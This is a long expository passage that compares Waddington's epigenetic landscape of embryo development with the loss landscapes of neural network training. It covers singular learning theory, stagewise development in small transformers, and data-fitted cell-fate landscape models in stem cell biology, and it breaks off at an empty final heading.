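# Waddington's epigenetic landscape as a picture of neural network training

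## Waddington's picture and the basics of network training

The epigenetic landscape is a picture of how an embryo develops. The British embryologist and geneticist Conrad Hal Waddington (1905–1975) published several versions of it. The best known, from 1957, shows a ball at the top of a sloping surface whose valleys branch as they descend. The ball represents part of an embryo, for example a cell, and the valley where it ends up represents what that part becomes, such as nerve or skin. Biologists have since written equations for surfaces of this kind. Some researchers have also applied the picture to artificial neural networks, because training a network also means moving downhill on a surface, one whose height is the network's error. How far the similarity goes beyond that is disputed. Many of the biologists whose mathematics bears on the dispute wrote about genes and never mentioned neural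 networks.

The word "epigenetic" has changed meaning since Waddington used it. He took it from epigenesis, the old doctrine that an embryo builds its structure step by step instead of containing it in miniature from the start. Biologists now mostly use it for heritable changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence. Fusco, Carrer and Serrelli (2014), in *The landscape metaphor in development*, write "Waddington's landscape" to avoid the confusion.

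### The drawings of 1940 and 1957

Waddington first pictured development as a railway. *Compelled by the Diagram* (Allen, 2015) traces the idea to a photograph, in a 1935 book, of a marshalling yard, where wagons roll down a hump and pass through switches that sort them into sidings. Branching track is a reasonable picture of a single genetic switch. In the fruit fly, for example, one mutant gene can turn part of an antenna into the clawed end of a leg. But every branch of development depends on the whole set of genes, and a railway line can't show the other genes. So in 1939 Waddington replaced the tracks with valleys, whose sides could stand for all the genes that help keep development on course.

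The first picture came a year later, as the frontispiece of Waddington's *Organisers & Genes* (1940). Navis, in *Epigenetic Landscape*, an entry in the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, identifies it as a sketch by John Piper of a river flowing downhill into a delta. The sketch has no ball. In the text, Waddington described the state of the developing tissue as a point. A disturbance shifts the point up the side of the valley, and it then runs back down to the floor. As Allen remarks, water does not do this. But a river has one advantage over a ball, because it flows down all its branches at once, much as an embryo produces all its tissues at once.

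The version in Waddington's *Principles of Embryology* (1956) has several balls on a grooved slope instead of a river. Each ball has a "bias" that corresponds to the conditions in one region of the fertilised egg, so different balls roll into different grooves and end at different organs.

Waddington's *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957) contains the two figures that most people now associate with the landscape. One shows a ball about to roll down a slope with valleys that are shallow and run together near the top, then deepen and fan out lower down. The other shows the underside of such a surface, with a tangle of guy ropes running up to it from pegs in the ground. The pegs represent genes and the ropes represent their chemical effects, which together pull the surface into shape.

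Fusco and colleagues point out that the ball, usually taken for a cell, can be any developing system, from something inside a cell to a whole organism. In their reading, the ball's position gives the state of that system (the concentrations of its gene products, for example), its height gives a kind of developmental potential, and the tilt of the surface is the system's spontaneous tendency to change. They report that commentators disagree about the axes. Some treat every horizontal direction as a chemical concentration. The philosopher Melinda Fagan takes the direction towards the viewer to be time, which leaves only the sideways direction for the state of the tissue. The disagreement matters for any comparison with networks because a loss landscape has no time axis and each of its horizontal directions is a weight.

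In Waddington's landscape, a valley is a pathway of development, and a ridge is the barrier between two pathways. A branch point is a stage at which tissue can still develop in more than one way, a condition embryologists call competence. At that stage, a chemical signal from neighbouring tissue can push the ball into one valley or the other. Navis explains that a later signal does not change the tissue's path.

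Two of Waddington's terms recur in the later literature. A chreode, from the Greek for "necessary" and "path", is a course of development that a system tends to return to after a disturbance. In the drawing, it is the floor of a valley. Canalization is the buffering that keeps development on such a course, so that mild disturbances and small genetic differences do not change the end result.

Both terms rested on experiments. Waddington had described the abnormalities that about thirty genes produce in the fly's wing. The mutant forms were recessive, so a fly with one mutant and one normal copy of the gene grew a wing with no noticeable defect. Waddington took this as a sign that the path was canalized. Tissue also tended to become a wing or a leg and seldom anything in between, which is why the landscape has separate valleys. At certain times, which Waddington called "epigenetic crises",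 development was unusually unstable and a slight disturbance had large effects later.

Waddington warned in his 1957 book that the landscape "only provides a rough and ready picture" and does not bear rigorous interpretation (quoted in *Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, a 2012 post from the University of Edinburgh library's archive). He valued it because it was comforting to have some mental picture at all. All later mathematical versions take the landscape further than he recommended.

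### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this through several layers to produce an output. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs right.

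The loss is a single number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones over a set of examples. Each setting of the weights has one loss, so the loss landscape is a surface whose horizontal position is the setting of all the weights and whose height is the loss. With two weights, it can be drawn as an ordinary hilly surface, but with a billion weights it has a billion horizontal directions, and a drawing can show at best a thin slice of it.

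Fusco and colleagues define a landscape as a function that assigns one number to each combination of several variables. A network's loss is such a function by construction, so we know its landscape exists. Researchers have to find out whether a developing cell has one, because many systems move in ways that no height function can reproduce.

Training starts from weights that are mostly random and improves them by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is the list of its slopes in every weight direction. It points the way the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm steps the opposite way:

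new weights = old weights − η∇L

The learning rate η sets how long the steps are. Computing the slope over all the examples is too slow in practice, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small, new random batch of examples at each step. The estimate is correct on average, but any single step may be off, so the path downhill jitters.

A gradient system always moves straight down the slope of one fixed height function. Plain gradient descent with very small steps is such a system, while SGD is one only approximately. Neither behaves quite like a real ball, which gathers speed and can roll through a hollow and up the far side. Plain gradient descent has no momentum, so its speed depends only on the slope at its current position.

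Training slows down wherever the ground levels out. A point where the slope is zero in every direction is called a critical point, and it can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. A minimum has no lower ground next to it, and a maximum has no higher ground. At a saddle, as at a mountain pass, some directions lead up and others lead down. Gradient descent would stop for good exactly at a saddle, but the smallest push in a downhill direction would start it moving again.

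The terms for such motion come from dynamical systems theory. An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, and its basin is the set of starting points that end there. A separatrix is the boundary between two basins. Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2014), in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, match these terms to Waddington's drawing for a circuit of two genes that repress each other. The attractors are the differentiated states, the separatrix is the ridge, and a saddle sits on that ridge. The route down from the saddle to an attractor is the valley floor, or chreode.

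So far the surface has been fixed. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of resting states as an outside condition varies, so it requires a surface that can change shape. For example, the shape of the curve V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½rx² depends on an adjustable parameter, r. When r is negative, the curve has a single minimum at x = 0. When r is positive, x = 0 is the top of a small hump, with a minimum on each side at x = √r and x = −√r. A ball resting at zero would now have to go left or right, although nothing has touched it. Increasing r further moves the two valleys apart.

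### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows most of these features has two weights, a and b, in a row. It multiplies its input x by a and the result by b, so that it computes f(x) = abx. Suppose the task is to multiply by a fixed number c. If the inputs have an average square of 1, half the average squared error comes to

L = ½(c − ab)²

If c = 1, the network should return its input, and the slopes are −b(1 − ab) along a and −a(1 − ab) along b. Starting from a = b = 0.5, one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 raises both weights to 0.5375 and lowers the loss from about 0.281 to 0.253.

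Both slopes vanish if a = b = 0, and they vanish if ab = 1. There are no other cases.

The origin, a = b = 0, is a saddle point where the loss is ½. Along the line a = b = t, the loss is L = ½(1 − t²)², which falls to zero at t = 1, while along the line a = t, b = −t, it is L = ½(1 + t²)², which only rises away from the origin.

The condition ab = 1 describes two curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The loss is zero everywhere on both curves, so every point on them is a minimum. With the settings (1, 1), (2, ½) or (−1, −1), the network returns its input unchanged. These settings are therefore the same point in function space, where networks that compute the same thing count as one point. Moving along either curve changes the weights but not the loss, which is a simple case of degeneracy. It also means that the attractor, in the strict sense, is the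 whole curve rather than any single point on it.

With very small steps, the network ends on the positive curve if its starting weights have a positive sum and on the other curve if the sum is negative. If the sum is exactly zero, the weights move to the saddle and stay there. The line a + b = 0 is therefore the ridge between the two basins, and the saddle lies on it. The straight line from the saddle to (1, 1) is a chreode in the sense of Verd and colleagues.

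The sketch resembles one fork of Waddington's drawing and suggests the correspondences below. Each is a proposal to be tested and depends on a condition that may turn out false.

| In Waddington's drawing | Proposed counterpart in training | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | The current setting of all the weights | The thing that takes on a fate is the whole network, not some unit inside it |
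| Height | Loss | Differences in height are a guide to where training goes |
| Valley | Basin | Different basins contain networks that behave differently |
| Branch point | Saddle | Paths divide on a fixed surface, with no change in the surface itself |

There are roughly four views of what the picture is worth, some developed for cells and some for networks. The most favourable is that training passes through stages, and that features of the loss landscape such as saddles and degenerate regions determine those stages. Some mathematicians of cell fate would keep the resting points and the routes between them but drop the heights, which they think add little. Others hold that slope explains only part of the motion, a concern that started in biology. Bhattacharya, Zhang and Andersen (2011) observe in *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* that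 a gene circuit is generally not a gradient system. Critics think the picture misleads because it encourages people to expect a fixed surface with a few clean forks where there may be no such surface.

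## The view that training passes through stages set by the loss landscape

The researchers who apply Waddington's picture most literally to networks work on developmental interpretability, which tries to explain the machinery inside a trained network by watching it form. They include Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Liam Carroll and Susan Wei. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that no two cells are exactly alike, but cells of one type all pass the same milestones on the way to their final form. No two training runs follow the same path either, because their starting weights and the order of their examples are random. Hoogland and colleagues proposed that networks also share milestones, and they read their results as evidence for "a simple macroscopic developmental landscape in the sense of Waddington" that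 governs the small-scale details of training.

The argument begins with the fact that gradient descent slows down near critical points. If the two-weight network starts with tiny positive weights, close to the saddle at the origin, its loss stays near ½ for a long time and then drops to zero. Someone who saw only the loss would describe two stages. Drawing on statistics, the group adds that the critical points of a large network are usually degenerate, some much more than others, and that the degree of degeneracy helps determine which ones a learner settles near and in what order. To test this, they needed a way to measure degeneracy.

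### The local learning coefficient

Near a local minimum of the loss, the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

For an ordinary bowl, L = a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. For the two-weight network with c = 1, the loss near the minimum (1, 1) is below ε wherever ab is within √(2ε) of 1, which is a thin strip along the curve of minima. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A lower λ means more degeneracy. If we cut ε to a quarter, the disc loses three quarters of its area, while the strip loses only half.

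In simple cases, λ can be found by adding up a contribution from each direction. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½, one in which it rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and a flat one adds nothing. The LLC therefore also measures complexity, since it increases with the number of weights that have to be set correctly. Steepness doesn't affect it, so 100a² + b² has the same λ as a² + b².

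The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima. His original coefficient concerned the lowest points of the whole landscape. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the local version is more practical because researchers rarely have access to those points.

### The free energy formula

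Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which works differently from SGD. It never settles on one setting of the weights. It starts with a prior, a spread of probability over all settings, and after seeing n examples it shifts probability towards the settings that fit them. The result is the posterior. A region of weight space holds a large share of the posterior if its free energy F is low, and for large n

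F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

Here L is the loss at the best point in the region, λ is the LLC there, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant c collects smaller contributions, including the region's prior probability. The middle term arises because a learner with n examples can tell apart losses that differ by about 1/n. The settings it can't distinguish from the best one by their loss fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

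Suppose one region is simple but has a high loss, while another is complex but has a low loss. With few examples, the simple region can have the lower F. But nL grows faster than λ log n, so with enough examples the complex region has the lower F. The posterior shifts abruptly from the simple region to the complex one, because each region's share of it depends exponentially on F.

### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

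Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network small enough to analyse almost completely. The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and is trained to recover the original six. The network stores each input as an arrow in a plane. It also has a bias for each input, a number it adds to the matching output before setting negative outputs to zero. With two numbers for each arrow and one for each bias, the network has 18 adjustable numbers.

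Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons are critical points of this loss. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the 6-gon, the network stores all six inputs. The full catalogue has 18 families, many of them squares in which some corners never produce an output.

SGD paused at these shapes. Chen and colleagues first started it from a square with a little noise added and trained on 1,000 examples. Most of the 30 runs stayed at one critical point, but several moved on. One went from a square with an idle corner to a full square and then to a pentagon. The last step lowered the loss from about 0.104 to 0.069 and raised the LLC by about 2. In a second set of experiments, 400 runs from more varied starting points also levelled off at losses that matched the catalogue. Whenever a run moved from one shape to another,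 its loss fell and its estimated LLC rose.

The 5-gon and 6-gon allow an exact test of the formula, because each one's LLC, λ, is half the number of directions that change the loss. Rotating the whole 6-gon leaves its loss unchanged, so one of its 18 directions is flat and the other 17 give λ = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 7.

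The constants come mainly from the prior. Chen and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, which adds half the sum of the squared weights to F. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so its constant is 6.378, while the 5-gon's is 3.624. The losses are 0.04819 and 0.06874. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.754

which gives n ≈ 601. Without the constants, the crossing would fall near 445, so the prior delays the 6-gon by about 156 examples.

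| Examples (n) | F of the 5-gon | F of the 6-gon |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64.2 | 69.3 |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 |

At 300 examples, the gap of 5.1 means the 5-gon's region should hold about 170 times as much of the posterior as the 6-gon's. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, the 6-gon became dominant at between 600 and 700 examples. This agrees closely with the formula, even though the formula is strictly valid only as n goes to infinity. The formula is less reliable for small n, and below about 400 examples the samples also became hard to classify.

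However, this result concerns Bayesian learning, where the switch happens as the learner receives more examples. An SGD run has a fixed set of examples and changes with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that a high barrier between two regions could prevent SGD from making a move that happens easily in the posterior.

They therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. The reverse need not hold. Of the eight kinds of move seen in SGD, six appeared to have such an antecedent and two were inconclusive. If we ignore constants, two free energies can cross only when the region with the lower loss has the higher LLC. The hypothesis therefore implies that a move that lowers the loss should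 also make the network more complex, which can be checked in larger networks.

### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues then studied two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was a language model with about 3 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Both tasks lead to in-context learning, in which a network uses earlier parts of its input to improve later predictions without changing its weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the study in a journal as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

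The team estimated the LLC at many checkpoints because nobody can list the critical points of networks this large. From each checkpoint, they ran short random walks through nearby weights, with a pull back towards the start. The estimate is the average rise in loss over these walks, multiplied by a fixed factor. It is small when the surroundings are degenerate, because the walks keep reaching points with low loss.

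They placed a stage boundary wherever the curve of LLC against training time went level. These are pauses in the LLC and need not be pauses in the loss. The exact boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling a curve level, but after those choices the procedure needs no human judgment. It found five stages in each network. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues reported the following:

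| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | The first half of an induction circuit began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | The second half formed, and in-context learning appeared |
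| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | The team found no significant change |

An induction circuit continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, the model's vocabulary splits the name "Dursley" into three pieces, so once the name has appeared, the circuit lets the model complete later occurrences from the first piece alone. The circuit consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

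The main reason to take the stages seriously is that the descriptions in the last column come from separate measurements. At the end of LM1, for example, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (the unit also used for the loss) of the best possible score for a predictor that sees only the current token. Until then, removing all information about word position made almost no difference to the model's performance, but it began to matter straight afterwards. The first four stages appeared in all five runs that the team trained from different random starts.

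In the regression network, standard measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC revealed, which supports the group's claim that degeneracy in particular matters. However, the team knew from earlier work by Olsson and colleagues that this kind of language model would form an induction circuit, and they chose some of their measurements to detect one. The LLC estimate did not rely on that knowledge, but the match between pauses in the LLC and the model's abilities is still a correlation.

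### Stages in which the network becomes simpler

In LM3, the loss fell by 0.18 and the LLC also fell, which breaks the toy model's rule. Under the free energy formula, ignoring constants, a region with both a lower loss and a lower LLC is preferable at every n. The free energies of the two regions therefore never cross, so a switch in the posterior can't explain this stage.

A drop of 1.57 is small next to the rises before it and could be noise, but larger drops in the regression network make that harder to believe. That network's LLC rose by 21.4 in the first stage, when it learned to guess zero, the average answer, and by 149 in the second, when it learned to use the examples in its input. The LLC then fell by 12.3 in the third stage and 44.1 in the fourth, while the loss kept falling slightly, by 0.07 and 0.05. In the fifth stage, the LLC rose again by 3.56. Repeated estimates of this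 network's LLC typically differed by only about 4, much less than either drop.

Here the team identified a likely cause. During the third and fourth stages, many weights in the network's normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through, went to zero. The output then no longer depended on many of the other weights, which is a simple form of degeneracy. The network also got worse at handling unusually large inputs, though it kept improving on typical ones. Hoogland and colleagues have no comparable explanation for LM3, though they suggest that interactions between attention heads are involved.

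The theory does allow for some simplification. *Patterning* (2026) states that, among solutions with equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower LLC. A learner that has found a complicated solution could therefore drift to a simpler one that works equally well. But this doesn't explain why the simpler solution came second. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. They add that the theory of deep linear networks (networks without the nonlinear step) has the same gap, because it too describes only growing complexity.

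### Milestones without resting points

A more basic difficulty is that the toy model's critical points do not carry over to language models. In the toy model, the slope of the loss is almost zero at each milestone. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the 2024 paper, acknowledges that a language model's loss keeps falling without levelling off at each milestone, and that "the gradients never come close to vanishing". The LLC is also strictly defined only at a local minimum, and the post describes using it throughout training as a "slight sleight of hand".

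Their working hypothesis is that, at a milestone, part of the network has reached a critical point for part of the data. The end of LM1 may be an example. By then the model is nearly as good as it can be at predicting from the current token alone, but the total slope is still steep because the model can improve in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, the stages are real, but a single ball on a single surface describes them poorly because different parts of the network reach critical points at different times.

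Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that the random walks gave stable estimates even far from any minimum, where one would expect the walks to drift downhill. In an appendix to the journal version, they suggest that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of some other height function, one for which the current weights are at a critical point. They compare this to Waddington's ideas and leave it to future work. Until someone identifies such a function, the LLC curve is a useful empirical signal, but its connection to the theory is incomplete.

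The journal version is also more cautious in other ways. It omits the opening passage about cells and the statement about a simple macroscopic landscape. It still cites Waddington, alongside the mathematician René Thom, for the general idea that degeneracy in a height function can produce development in stages. The first version also contained a conjecture that development would stay simple on the large scale even in much larger models. In the journal version, the two networks are "case studies", and the results are "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development. The team now says that others need to check the link in more kinds of network and find out whether it is causal.

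### Work since 2025

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), one of several later studies that build on the stages, returns to the 3-million-weight model with a different biological comparison. It treats pieces of text as cells. For each piece, 16 numbers, one per attention head, measure how that head's weights bear on the model's prediction, and the paper treats these numbers as gene activity. On a map of the results, the pieces showed little grouping by type of text at the end of LM1, but the groups separated rapidly during LM2 and LM3. Four runs from different random starts gave very similar maps, which also revealed a previously unnoticed structure for counting spaces. The similarity between the maps strengthens the case that development in this model is orderly, but all four runs used the same design and the same kind of data.

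*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces the loss. As in the toy model, the theory predicts that training goes from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. What happened in LM3 suggests looking for exceptions in stages where the LLC falls.

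Exact tests like the one with the polygons will remain rare. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that learning coefficients are generally difficult to calculate and require mathematics specific to each model. For transformers, researchers have only estimates. Some of these use versions of the LLC that track individual attention heads as they specialise, which comes closer to the idea that parts of a network have their own milestones.

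Other recent work suggests that a network can keep learning while its loss is level. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, where the loss often stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the networks had often already developed a partial solution, and their attention was slowly moving towards the right pattern. Intervening directly on the attention changed the length of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu found related signs early in the training of the large language models Pythia and OLMo. Such slow, hidden progress is compatible with a saddle, because a ball leaving one moves very slowly at first. It fits less well with defining a milestone as the moment when a structure has finished forming, since much of the next structure can form while the loss is level.

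## The view that resting points and routes matter, not heights

Many biologists who fit landscapes to cells expect less from the picture than the developmental interpretability group does. One school, which includes David Rand, Eric Siggia, James Briscoe, Meritxell Sáez, Archishman Raju and Francis Corson, holds that a cell's choice of fate is determined by a few attractors, the saddles between them and the routes that join them. Many height functions fit the same layout, so the school attaches little importance to any one of them.

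This view is appealing because it allows simpler models. Even a simple step in development may involve ten genes, and a model with an equation for each has more unknown constants than the data can determine. Yet the results are simple. Raju and Siggia (2023) observe in *A geometrical perspective on development* that disturbing an embryo typically changes how many cells take each known fate rather than creating new ones.

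Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, derive the heights from the layout. They start with a diagram whose arrows show which resting points a cell can travel between. They can then assign the resting points any heights, as long as every arrow points downhill, and a smooth surface can always be drawn through those heights. Two such surfaces differ only by stretching and bending if they rank the resting points in the same order.

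The school owes much of this to René Thom, whom Raju and Siggia credit as the first to link development with structural stability, the property that a small change to a system does not alter its qualitative behaviour. Thom's catastrophe theory shows that the typical bifurcations of a strict gradient system under a few outside controls reduce to a short list of polynomials in one or two variables, however many variables the system has. This is why the school expects a two-dimensional model to describe a decision that involves thousands of genes. But Thom's theorem applies only close to a bifurcation, and it leaves out events in which a route switches from one attractor to another. Rand and colleagues extended the classification to cover both cases for decisions among up to three states under two controls.

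More than one layout can sometimes fit the data. In the worm *C. elegans*, each cell in a row of precursors takes one of three fates, two of which form the vulva, and a neighbouring "anchor cell" signals to them. If experimenters destroy the anchor cell early, every precursor takes the non-vulval fate. If they destroy it at an intermediate time, the two vulval fates appear in equal proportions. Corson and Siggia concluded that the three attractors can't lie in a line, because the proportions would then vary with the timing. They chose a layout in which any fate can change into any other. However, Camacho-Aguilar, Warmflash and Rand fitted a model with a two-step decision to the same organ in *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models* (2021).

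### Downhill, but not straight downhill

The school's models need not be gradient systems. They are gradient-like, which means that some height always falls as the system moves, though the path may not be the steepest one. Apart from small adjustments at the resting points, their motion can be written as

dx/dt = −G(x)⁻¹∇V(x)

Here x is the state of the cell, V is the height and G is the metric, a matrix that defines the distance between nearby states and may vary from state to state. The steepest direction is the one with the largest drop per unit of distance, so it depends on the metric. A gradient system is the special case in which G is the identity matrix.

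The height changes at the rate

dV/dt = −∇Vᵀ G⁻¹∇V

The metric G has to be positive-definite, so V decreases wherever its slope is not zero, and the system stops only at the critical points of V. Changing G can't move, add or remove a critical point, but it bends the routes between them. G can also account for some circulating motion that a slope alone could not produce.

A theorem that Stephen Smale published in 1961 implies that a wide class of systems has this form. These systems have a finite number of resting points and no cycles, and small changes do not alter their qualitative behaviour. Rand and colleagues argue that development meets these conditions and that Waddington's metaphor is therefore "literally true". This result is weaker than it sounds, because the motion depends on the metric G as well as on V. If we replace V with e^V, which exaggerates every peak, and also multiply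 G by e^V, the motion stays exactly the same. We therefore could not identify the real surface from the motion alone.

V alone also doesn't determine where a cell goes. If a saddle lies above two attractors, its outgoing route may lead to either, and Rand and colleagues note that a small change can redirect it. A modeller has to supply either the routes or the metric. *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) recommends working directly with the vector field instead. The vector field consists of arrows that give a cell's direction and speed in every state, and it keeps the attractors without needing heights.

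### The same equation in training

Engineers often multiply the gradient by a matrix P before taking a step, which they call preconditioning:

new weights = old weights − ηP∇L

With very small steps and a positive-definite P that depends only on the current weights, this is the equation above, with the loss as V and P⁻¹ as G. In the simplest case, each weight has its own learning rate. Another case is natural gradient descent, which measures distance by how much the network's output probabilities change. Adam, a common method for training language models, fits only roughly because it has momentum and because it scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent slopes, which makes its P depend on the path taken. Newton's method can fail to fit at all, because its P is not positive-definite near a saddle and a step may go uphill.

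In the two-weight network with c = 1, changing the metric can change which curve of minima the network reaches, even though the loss, the saddle and both curves stay the same. With equal learning rates, a network that starts at a = 0.3 and b = −0.4 ends on the negative curve, at about (−0.98, −1.02), because the sum of its starting weights is negative. If b learns four times as fast as a, the ridge between the basins turns from the line a + b = 0 to the line 2a + b = 0. The same starting point is then on the other side of the ridge, and the network ends on the positive curve, at about (0.73, 1.38).

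The switch of valley is harmless here, but it would matter in a network whose valleys contained different solutions. The outcome of training depends on the training method as well as the loss landscape. Networks are easier to study than cells in this respect, because the engineer knows the loss and chooses the metric, while a biologist has to infer both.

### Stem cells under timed signals

Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022) tested the approach quantitatively in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*. They grew mouse embryonic stem cells in a dish for five days and controlled two signals, WNT and FGF, by adding and removing chemicals on a schedule. They measured the levels of five marker proteins using flow cytometry, which measures fluorescent labels on one cell at a time. The study produced 149 datasets from 23 schedules.

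The cells fell into clusters, which the team treated as attractors. Epiblast cells, the starting type, became either anterior neural cells or caudal epiblast, a type found at the tail end of the embryo. Caudal epiblast then produced mesoderm and posterior neural cells, which form the spinal cord.

These two decisions looked different in the data. At the epiblast stage, all the cells that left under a given signal moved towards the same fate. Sáez and colleagues modelled this as a binary choice, with the precursor's attractor between the two fates and a saddle on each side. A signal makes the precursor's attractor merge with one of the saddles and vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation), and the cells roll towards the fate on that side. A cell that has started towards one fate must go back through the middle to reach the other.

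Caudal epiblast cells instead left the precursor state at a fairly steady rate and became a mixture, with more mesoderm after longer exposure to WNT. In this arrangement, called a binary flip, a single saddle leads out of the precursor's basin, and the route beyond it runs to one of two fates. Signals can switch the route from one fate to the other without any attractor appearing or disappearing. Near the switching point, random fluctuations send some cells each way.

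The team joined the two layouts at the caudal epiblast and fitted the resulting 20-parameter model to 343 measured proportions of cells from seven schedules. They kept back 196 proportions from four other schedules, which the model predicted well overall. It correctly predicted that after only 12 hours of WNT activation, some cells on their way to caudal epiblast would return to the epiblast state, which the training data did not show. But it underestimated the number of caudal epiblast cells in several conditions.

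The model then did poorly on a harder test. Sáez and colleagues gave the cells 12 hours of WNT activation, interrupted it once or twice for three hours, and then kept it on. For two interruptions, the model predicted that about half the cells would be anterior neural by day 5 and that almost none would remain caudal epiblast. In the experiment, few cells became anterior neural and many stayed caudal epiblast. They refitted the model to include these results, which made the caudal epiblast attractor more stable.

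The refitted model correctly predicted two further results. Anterior neural cells kept their identity when the team switched both signals on at day 4. Removing WNT activation while blocking FGF, a combination missing from the earlier data, pushed caudal epiblast cells towards the posterior neural fate. But at intermediate doses, the predictions for posterior neural cells were off by up to 40 percentage points until the team replaced a straight-line dose response with an S-shaped one.

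The failed test shows that heights matter when there is noise. Without noise, a cell stays in a shallow basin as securely as in a deep one, but noise lets it escape at a rate that depends on the height of the barrier. The original fit had the right layout, but one of its basins was too shallow. Heights may not matter for which transitions are possible, but they affect how many cells make them in a given time. The fitted model was an ordinary gradient system with noise added. SGD is noisy too, so predicting how long a network stays near one solution would probably also require barrier heights.

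### Landscapes of the neural tube

The stem cell model described only cell fates, so its axes had no biological meaning. In 2025, Cislo, Delás and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Waddington's Landscape from Data*, fitted landscapes directly in the space of gene expression by modelling how the distribution of cells shifts over time. They applied the method to stem cells that imitate the lower half of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The valleys matched the known types of progenitor, the cells that later produce neurons. They captured the signal's effect by blending the landscapes for different signal levels in simple proportion.

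The largest test so far uses the same kind of tissue. Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, began with gene activity in about 40,000 mouse cells, sampled at ten time points under a high dose of a drug that mimics the signal Sonic Hedgehog. They expanded three or four known marker genes into sets of roughly 100 genes that distinguish the cell states. They then measured five proteins at four doses on days 4, 5 and 6.

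They also found a way to tell the two kinds of decision apart. In a binary flip, cells leave the precursor in one group and separate later, whereas in a binary choice they form two groups from the start. Most branchings in the neural tube were flips. In Waddington's 1957 drawing, valleys only divide, but they found that cells can reach a progenitor type called p3 by two separate routes, a direct one and a longer one through a type called pMN, which normally produces motor neurons.

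The model, fitted to days 4 and 6 at one dose, predicted the proportions on day 5. It also predicted days 4 and 6 from day 5 alone, which is more impressive because neither day lies between known points. Fontaine and colleagues then used landscapes fitted to constant doses to try new schedules. The table uses p0/p1 for the progenitors that form when the signal is low or absent.

| Signal schedule | Prediction | Result |
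|---|---|---|
| None for 24 hours, then high for 48 | Most cells join the group of states around pMN, and few become p3 | As predicted |
| High for 24 hours, then none for 48 | Many cells remain in p0/p1 | Almost no p0/p1 cells, much as under a constant high dose |
| None for 24 hours, then high for 72 | Most p3 cells arrive late, by the longer route | p3 cells appeared although the direct route was nearly empty |

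The failure in the second row came from assuming that the landscape changes back as soon as the signal stops. A refit gave nearly the same landscape as constant exposure, so in effect the landscape had not changed back. Sáez and colleagues had met a milder form of this problem and had to add a memory term, under which WNT activation lasting more than about 18 hours kept its effect for a while after they removed the drug. In both systems, the layout worked well, but the current signals alone did not determine it.

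Fontaine and colleagues also found a similar layout, including the two routes to p3, in human tissue grown from stem cells. They refitted the model to the human data, so its agreement with the cell proportions is weaker evidence than the mouse predictions.

### What would count as success for a network

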